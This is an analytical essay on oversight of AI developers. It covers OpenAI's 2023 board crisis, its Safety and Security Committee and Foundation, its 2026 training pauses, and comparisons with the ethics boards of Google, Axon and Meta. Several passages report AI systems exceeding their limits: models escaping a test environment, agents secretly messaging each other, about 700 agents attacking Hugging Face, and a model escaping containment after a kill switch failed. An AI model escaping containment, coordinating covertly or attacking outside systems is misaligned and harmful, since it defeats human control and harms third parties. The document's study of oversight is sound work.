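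By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back. On Sunday it instead hired Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming service Twitch, as a second interim chief executive. On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

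Late on 21 November OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, at first without board seats. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, chaired the new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024) listed Toner, McCauley and Sutskever as the directors who lost their seats.

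### What the review and the trial added

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

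The public has only this summary, which the special committee issued. The committee's members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and he regained his board seat on the day they released the findings. This doesn't make the findings false, and some of them favour the old board, including the conclusion that its public statement accurately gave its reasons.

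More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused them of abandoning the charity's mission. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reported that Toner described an approach from Sutskever as a starting point for the decision. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

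McCauley had thought the nonprofit structure could resist investors, but she said it depended on management keeping the directors informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted her as saying "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner gave an example in a 2024 podcast interview, saying the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Altman denied the central charge. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and attributed the conflict partly to misunderstandings. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The court did not have to decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

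Trust and safety are also harder to separate than WilmerHale's distinction implies. Part-time directors can't test a model themselves, so if they don't believe the chief executive's reports, they can't tell whether the model is safe. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Their paid expert witness David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be harmless. He was assuming that the lawyers' account was true.

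### Did the board lack power, lack preparation, or get it wrong?

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. Schizer testified that choosing and dismissing the chief executive is a basic task of a nonprofit board, and WilmerHale found that these directors had acted within their discretion. Altman left the job, and no court was needed to reinstate him.

The directors controlled a legal entity, but the company's value lay mostly in people who could leave it. Microsoft had the computers, a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and an open job offer to the staff. If the directors had not given in, they might have ended up overseeing an almost empty company while the same people built the same models at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with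 the mission. That might be true if the work stopped, but the work was about to move to Microsoft.

The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Money may not have been why they signed, since many admired Altman and the board had told them almost nothing that might have changed their minds. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

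The second reading, that the board was badly prepared, fits the events best. The directors had months of complaints from senior people but gave the staff only one vague sentence of explanation. Their chosen successor turned against them within the weekend. They had apparently not worked out what Microsoft would do, although it was the one company that could hire all the staff at once. The board would have had a better chance of making the dismissal last if it had prepared a written account of its reasons, a plan for Microsoft's response and a successor committed to staying.

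But preparing openly is also risky. Toner has said the directors kept the decision secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he knew. Their fear was reasonable, given how quickly he won over the staff after the dismissal. More time would have helped both sides, and it is unclear which would have used it better.

Another possibility is that the board was wrong. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal supports this less than it seems to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The testimony of Sutskever, Murati and McCauley makes it hard to believe that the directors invented the problem. But the board could have tried something short of dismissal, such as a formal warning or an outside investigation. Skipping those steps led to a contest over who should run OpenAI, which Altman was always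 likely to win among people who had chosen to work for him.

The dismissal did not test the narrower power that matters most for safety, the power to stop a particular model. An order to delay a release would have left Altman in his job and given the employees much less reason to revolt. But such an order depends on honest information from the chief executive, which the directors thought they lacked.

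Altman's victory also changed who supervised OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Her team, which studied the risks of AGI, learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve it.

### The Safety and Security Committee and the Foundation

OpenAI then gave a board committee the narrower power to stop releases. When the board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was helping to review his own decisions. That August Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined the board and the committee. In September the board made the committee an oversight body under Kolter, without Altman, and gave it the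 power to stop releases. The German technology site heise questioned its independence in *OpenAI founds independent body*, because every member was also an OpenAI director.

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require such a committee on the board of every AI startup. This would stop a company from abolishing the committee once it became inconvenient, but the same board would still pick its members.

A larger change came with the restructuring of October 2025. OpenAI had first proposed to take the nonprofit out of the supervision of the business altogether. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, pressed it to drop that plan. In Delaware the attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)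 put it. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now known as the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Its main terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' profits.
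- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
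- Within a year, a second director besides the chair must serve on the Foundation's board alone.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, or to give up its right to appoint directors. Material changes to the committee's authority also need advance notice.

The Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that it was unusual for a minority holder to have such oversight. The Foundation's special shares give the charity far more say over the directors than its stake would, as ten-vote shares do for a founder.

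The rule on profits is stricter than the balancing that the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. An OpenAI director can't use revenue to justify a vote to release a risky model. But the Foundation's stake is worth roughly $200 billion, so a halt that took a tenth off OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $20 billion. A director might be tempted to count that as a loss to the mission.

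California can take disputes over the memorandum to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't cancel it alone. This gives an outsider the power to enforce the terms, which the Accord lacks. That power is limited because most of the terms concern corporate structure and an attorney general has no team testing models. The 21 days give the state time to object or sue, but not a veto.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal and AI-policy advocates against the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the first plan.

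### One set of directors on two boards

The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors would be a stronger check if fewer people sat on both boards. In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor's company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a large OpenAI customer.

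Paul Christiano's appointment that month raised the number of Foundation directors to eleven, two of whom serve only the Foundation. A majority is six, so at least four directors who sit on both boards would have to support any vote to remove the company's directors. In a crisis like that of 2023, those four would have to vote to remove colleagues from both boards, or themselves, as directors of the company.

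The Foundation's directors, including Altman, choose new directors themselves, without a vote by anyone outside the board. Altman has only one vote, so he has much less control over the board than Musk or Zuckerberg has over theirs. This process can still produce a board whose members get along with the chief executive, because candidates who don't are less likely to be invited. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thought the 2025 terms were better than the earlier proposals but worried about people with seats on both boards. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

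### From test results to a release

OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A decision passes through four stages:

1. Staff test the model for these abilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI employees, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. It then makes a recommendation.
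3. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can accept the decision, demand further safeguards or halt the release.

The committee therefore acts after the chief executive and relies mostly on evidence gathered by his employees. A weak test or an over-generous reading of the results at the second stage could go unnoticed at the other two. One advantage of this order is that Altman can't overrule the committee afterwards if its contract gives it the approval right described in the memorandum.

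Neither the contract nor OpenAI's understanding of "safety and security" is public. Not For Private Gain also pointed out in September 2026 that the Preparedness Framework dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has more legal force. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a California penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that investors valued at $852 billion that March. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level, "critical", is only in the older, voluntary framework. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its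 practices.

### What the committee has stopped

The best evidence of the committee at work is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said. He added that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

Few company safety boards have a comparable record. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and there is no publicly known case in which it refused a release outright. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the delays were too short to be worth contesting.

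The committee looks weaker on the first of the five tests, which is whether it learns of a problem in time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since 12 May, the day Kolter testified. On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test was "not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

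It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but the investigation comes after the harm. The harm occurred before any release, so the committee's clearest power, to halt a release, would not have helped even if it had known about the warnings. The committee could perhaps have used its wider authority over safety practices in development if someone had asked it in June to decide whether the tests should continue.

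A committee of part-time directors needs its own staff to notice such warnings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but his description leaves out the power of the Foundation's committee to overrule the company on safety.

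### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in the months after the attack. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. Its Preparedness Framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and it suspended internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

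Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had halted reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra in early September.

The company's announcement of the slowdown, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses "we" throughout and never mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Management most likely ordered the pause, partly because the company's own framework required one. The committee may have pressed for it in private, but there is no public sign that it did.

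A second pause followed after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. Training and evaluation of the most capable models resumed on 1 October. This pause also looks like management's decision, although it is less clear who ordered it.

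Both pauses were expensive, and they are evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop. They are much weaker evidence that the committee could stop a chief executive who wanted to continue, because in August and September management had just suffered an embarrassing failure and had its own reasons to be careful. A harder test would be a model that seems to work well, when a rival is about to release something similar and the only reason to stop is a disputed test result.

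The pauses also show that some orders have to come from staff. Under procedures OpenAI adopted in August, monitoring tools alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A committee could hardly meet within an hour, but it could set the rule in advance and decide what evidence management needs before restarting.

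A halt order also achieves little if the equipment fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that, by November, could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had also introduced reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The earlier review covers the move to internal use, which is outside the committee's power over releases.

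### Would the committee survive a real fight?

The Foundation's board controls who sits on the committee. The memorandum requires advance notice to California of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. It made Kolter chair at the time of the restructuring but did not guarantee him a term. Delaware's broader condition, which requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", might cover his removal.

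If the committee blocked an important model, some of the pressures of 2023 would return. Employees and investors would have a financial stake in the release, especially because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Microsoft or another rival could again offer jobs. But the committee would have two advantages over the directors of 2023. It could leave Altman in his post, so nobody would have to choose between him and the board, and it could cite a power that OpenAI had agreed to in writing with two states. It would still need to explain its decision quickly and in detail, which the old board failed to do.

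### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He is one of the best-known researchers on aligning AI with human intentions. He led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train most chatbots. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and worked on model evaluation at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

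In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that no part of the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He called his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

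Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second specialist in AI safety, so Kolter no longer has to make most of the technical arguments himself. Christiano is also the second Foundation-only director that the attorneys general had required by late October. As a non-voting observer on the company's board, he can hear management's plans before they reach the committee. But he has only one vote, and the committee still relies on OpenAI's staff for its evidence, so the formal balance of power has barely changed.

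Christiano's strongest leverage may be the threat to resign. If he left and said that OpenAI had ignored a serious danger, governments, employees and journalists would take notice, though they might not for a lesser-known director. Altman and the other directors know this, so they have a reason to listen to him. But the threat works only if Christiano learns of the danger and is free to talk about it, and directors normally have to keep company information confidential.

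The same appointment may weaken scrutiny from outside. Christiano could previously criticise OpenAI with no duty to it. He can now say less, although he sees more, and his presence may reassure people who would otherwise have asked harder questions. The government's AI centre, where he is a senior adviser, also loses some of his help. The OpenAI Foundation said in a note to its announcement that he would recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of models, so he cannot help the centre test models from OpenAI's rivals either.

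Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how the committee uses him. An expert inside the company is more useful than another outside critic if he can stop a dangerous release, but less useful if management outvotes him or never informs him. Christiano asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could make that easier by naming the two models it delayed and publishing its reasons.

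## What happened when technology companies set up their own ethics and oversight boards?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, at least on paper, halt the release of a model. Earlier boards at technology companies had much less power. Google announced an outside council on AI in 2019 and closed it nine days later. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, spent years asking for legal independence and never got it. Most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for armed drones. Meta's Oversight Board is still running and can overrule the company, but only on what users may post.

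### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It hoped outside experts would help it avoid scandals, staff protests and legal trouble over AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Google picked all eight members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state, and did not say whether it would pay them. The council was not a separate legal body and had no power to make decisions. Under the plan in Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), it would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and Google would publish a summary.

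Controversy over the council began before its first meeting. Google had also appointed Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed an open letter asking Google to remove her because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. On 4 April Google closed it, writing that it "can't function as we wanted".

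Google's council never reviewed a product, so nobody learned whether the company would have taken its advice. But the episode shows that a company can easily close a body that exists only because the company announced it. As in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, staff had more influence over the outcome than the appointed overseers.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said in remarks on the Oxford Martin School's website that he understood Google's offer was not the highest and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". Google did not announce who sat on this board or what it decided. DeepMind was more open about a separate panel for its work with British hospitals. The panel included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet and first met in June 2016. It ended after Google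 took over the health work in 2018.

DeepMind's managers kept negotiating for more autonomy, with proposals that included a partial spin-off and a legal form that nonprofits use. Google called off the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

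By then the managers had little bargaining power, because Google owned the company and they had no votes to force a change. Their best chance had been before the sale, when they could still refuse the offer. It is also unclear whether autonomy would have made DeepMind's work much safer. It would have protected DeepMind from Google's executives, but someone would still have had to supervise DeepMind's own executives.

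In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes a later attempt to influence the company from inside by sending a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who the employee says left it unattended until Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon that did not rule out killer robots or mass surveillance. This is only one side of the story, but an independent board would at least have given the employee someone else to take the proposal to.

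### Axon's ethics board

Axon appointed the first members of its ethics board and paid them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board held two regular meetings a year. It could only advise, although its operating principles required Axon to consult it.

Advice from Axon's AI ethics board had some effect for several years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

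The board also spent more than a year studying drones armed with Tasers. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to station the drones in schools and other public places. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Four days after the announcement, nine of the 12 resigned, and Axon halted the project, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported.

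The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon was exploring armed drones again and had bought a Belgian drone maker, though it had no armed drone for sale. The old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. An Axon executive led the new advisory council, and Axon did not publish the council's reports or operating principles.

The pause on facial recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that can recognise faces, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Barry Friedman, the ethics board's former chair, told the Associated Press (via Sentinel Colorado) that he was worried about the lack of public debate and expert vetting.

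Smith did not hold a majority of Axon's votes. A chief executive can easily override an advisory board without founder control.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, made its board more separate from the company. It set up a trust, which owns a separate company that employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. Meta appointed the trustees and picked the first four co-chairs, then chose the other initial members with them. Since then, a committee of the board has selected new members under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023). Members serve three-year terms and reportedly receive six-figure pay. According to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020), the company "cannot" remove them.

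If Meta's Oversight Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also apply the ruling to copies of the post where that is technically and operationally feasible, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). On policy, the board can only make recommendations, and Meta must reply to them publicly. FIPP's *6 questions about Facebook’s planned oversight body* (2019) noted that the charter denies the board any powers "beyond those expressly defined".

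The board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but told Facebook it could not leave its length undefined. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

By July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, as two board members report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). Meta had paid more than $280 million to fund the board, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. That is about $1.4 million per decision, although the money also covers policy work and some of it may be unspent. A single decision can take months.

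The limits of the board's power became clear in January 2025, when Zuckerberg ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened Meta's rules on hate speech. Meta had sometimes consulted the board on major policy changes, but Engadget reported that it did not this time. The board could still rule on individual posts under the new rules, but it could not restore the old ones.

Meta also decides how much more money to give the board, though it cannot take back what it has already paid into the trust. In the spring of 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the board. In May Meta added $13 million, which the board said would keep it running through 2028. Two years earlier Meta had promised at least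 $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters.

The Oversight Board would also like to work for AI developers, which could bring in other income. This would require changes to its governing documents, which Meta had not approved by April 2026. Such work could also create new conflicts of interest. The trust's chairman, Stephen Neal, is a director of Nvidia, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*.

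### Why only Meta's board could overrule its company

Meta promised in writing to obey its Oversight Board on a defined type of decision. It could not dismiss members for a ruling it disliked, and it had already handed over the money to pay them. Axon's board and Google's council had none of these protections.

Obeying the Oversight Board's decisions also cost Meta almost nothing, since each one meant restoring or deleting a single post. Halting a major product can cost billions of dollars. A company that gives up power voluntarily will tend to give up the decisions that matter least to its profits, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that a developer would obey a similar board's decision about an AI model.

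None of the four boards could stop a company from developing a product. Google's council and Axon's board could only advise, and Google refused DeepMind the legal independence that might have led to stronger oversight. The Oversight Board's binding power applies only once someone has posted content, after Meta has built and launched the product. The board pushed Meta to label AI-generated content, and Meta has since labeled billions of items. But Meta never needed the board's permission to release its Llama AI models.

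### How to design a stronger board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the most detailed guide to these choices. It sorts them under five headings: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. It doesn't recommend one design for every company, and it treats a board as one safeguard among several. Still, its options can be combined into a fairly demanding board for a founder-controlled AI developer.

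The board's responsibilities would include approving each major release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so the board should also have a say over dangerous experiments and staff use of new models.

A board of employees learns more about what is going on in the company, but management can dismiss its members. An outside board is more independent but relies on the company for information. One compromise is an outside board whose members regularly attend internal meetings.

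It also matters whether the board's power comes from a contract or from company law. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that breaks a contract usually only has to pay compensation. That compensation could be tiny, because an ethics board loses no money when a company releases a dangerous model. Rights that come from the company's charter or from a special class of shares can usually be enforced directly. The strongest version would therefore give the outside board a special share and require its consent as a shareholder before the company releases any model above a set level of capability.

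A separate formation committee would choose the first members, and the board would choose their successors. Members could be removed only by a large majority and for serious misconduct, never for an unwelcome decision. Together, they would need technical, legal and ethical expertise. Most existing boards are part-time, but reviewing a frontier model is hard to do in a few hours a month, so at least some members should work full-time for a proper salary.

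Voting rules can decide the outcome when the board is divided. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority requirement can bias a board towards inaction. For AI releases, the effect depends on whether a release goes ahead if the board does nothing. Suppose a nine-member board needs six votes to act. If it must vote to stop a release, the founder needs only four members' support, compared with six if it must vote to approve one. The approval rule is safer, though it also lets four members block a harmless model.

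The board would also need several years' funding in advance, its own staff, the right to see documents and speak to employees, and money for outside tests. Yoshino and Lemos ask for similar protection for members and funding, and would also require the board to publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Publication makes it harder for a company to ignore a decision quietly, but an AI board would have to keep some details secret, such as how to make a model help with a weapon.

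### What the founder could take back

A founder who agrees to such a board may later regret it. Some of the safeguards would be much easier to undo than others:

| Feature of the board | Could the founder reverse it? |
|---|---|
| A council of employees | Yes, at once, as chief executive |
| A contract with an outside board | Yes, by letting it expire or by breaking it and paying compensation |
| Money already in an irrevocable trust | No |
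| Future funding | Yes, unless the company has made a binding commitment |
| Members' terms and the choice of successors | Not directly, if the outside body controls its own rules |
| Access to staff and documents | Often in practice, by delaying or withholding information |
| An approval right in the company's charter | Usually, with the founder's votes and a cooperative board of directors |
| An approval right attached to a special share | Not without the holder's consent, if the terms are drafted well |

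The special share is the hardest to undo because Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would harm its special rights. The charter's wording matters because Delaware courts have allowed companies to remove such rights through a merger when the charter did not clearly cover mergers. A founder with several companies could also move the model, or the people who built it, to another of them, so the approval right would have to cover any sale, licence or transfer of the model as well as its release.

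Even then, the founder would keep control of the company's staff and could appoint directors who disliked the board. A court could order the company to respect the special share, but only if somebody learned of the breach in time to ask for one. The board's access to information is therefore as important as its legal rights, and much harder to secure by contract.

The larger obstacle is getting a founder to agree. A founder with most of the votes can refuse to create the special share, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an outside board with such strong powers. Google's refusal to give DeepMind independence supports that expectation. A founder is most likely to agree early, when the company is small and wants to attract researchers who care about safety. The restriction would still bind the founder later, when breaking it would be more profitable.

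### What a board without power can still do

Even a purely advisory board can give a company expertise it lacks. Axon's decisions on facial recognition and social-media data are fairly good evidence for this, although the reversal in Edmonton shows that the benefit can be temporary. After Meta's Oversight Board persuaded the company to allow a protest slogan against Iran's Supreme Leader, Instagram posts with the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts, according to the board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. After Meta relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the number of widely viewed daily posts containing it rose by 19.5%. Both figures are before-and-after comparisons by an interested party, and news events may explain part of the change. They also measure freedom of speech, so they are weak evidence of whether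 a board would notice a dangerous model.

There is better evidence that a board can create a public record. The Oversight Board publishes its reasons, and one of its inquiries revealed that Meta removed more content over "shaheed" than over any other single word. In July 2026 the board published research on how AI models, including one of Meta's, may restrict free expression. Meta was not involved in the study, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. That October, with its funding after 2028 still uncertain, the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement on Meta's handling of elections. Axon's board also had a record, but Axon could take it down because it was on the company's own website.

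Critics worry that a weak board mostly helps the company look responsible. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such boards was "very problematic". Such a board may replace regulation without doing a regulator's job. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, argued that ethics needs law to back it up.

A board can also make a resignation informative. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a company is ignoring a serious danger. Well-informed board members would resign in half of the cases where it was, and in 5% of the cases where it wasn't. If they resign, the chance that the company is ignoring a danger rises to

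(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

If they stay, it falls to about 6%. But if the company tells the members nothing, they are equally likely to resign in either case, and outsiders learn nothing from whether they do. Acquisti left Google's council before it had looked at any products, so the public learned from his departure about a dispute over the council's membership, not about the products.

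The Axon resignations were far more informative, because the nine members who left together had studied the drones for over a year and explained their reasons in detail. Their departure probably helped pause the project, though Axon was also facing a public outcry. In January 2023 the former members published a report on the risks of armed drones, with recommendations for lawmakers. By then they could no longer question Smith as board members and had no right to see what Axon was building.

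## How much difference do independent directors make?

Axon's ethics board could only advise, and its members could no longer see inside the company after they quit. An independent director of a listed company can vote on who runs it and has a legal right to see its records. The Accord relies on such directors for its fourth layer, the board committee that receives the auditors' findings. Since 2003 the main US stock exchanges have required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, so economists have had many such boards to study.

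### What the exchanges mean by "independent"

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) define independence in nearly the same way. The board must first decide that a director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment (Nasdaq) or no material relationship with the company (NYSE). A set of fixed tests then excludes some people whatever the board thinks. The main ones cover the past three years and exclude:

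- employees of the company, and close relatives of its executive officers;
- anyone who received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months, apart from fees for board service;
- executives of a firm that does a lot of business with the company. Nasdaq's limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is larger, and the NYSE's is $1 million or 2%.

Audit committee members must meet a stricter independence test, which bars them from taking any consulting fee from the company. The test applies at controlled companies too.

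SpaceX needed experienced people for its audit committee when it listed on Nasdaq in June 2026. Within a week it appointed Roelof Botha, the former head of the venture capital firm Sequoia, as an independent director and committee member. The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO* called him well qualified and described his ties to Musk. iFeng's *SpaceX扩大董事会* (2026) added that he still advises Sequoia, which has backed several of Musk's other ventures, including the brain-implant company Neuralink and the purchase of Twitter.

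| Botha's tie to Musk or SpaceX | Do the fixed tests exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Musk hired him in 2000 to run PayPal's finances | No, because the job was at another company and ended long ago |
| The two have known each other for 25 years | No, the board decides whether this matters |
| Sequoia owns about 1.5% of SpaceX | No, because the exchanges don't treat owning shares as a bar |
| A member of his family has worked at SpaceX since January 2025 | Only if the relative is an executive officer |
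| He needs Musk's votes to keep his seat | No |

The last of these ties will matter first because Botha filled a vacancy and, according to Quartz (2026), serves only until the next annual meeting. All shareholders vote on his seat, so Musk can decide whether he keeps it.

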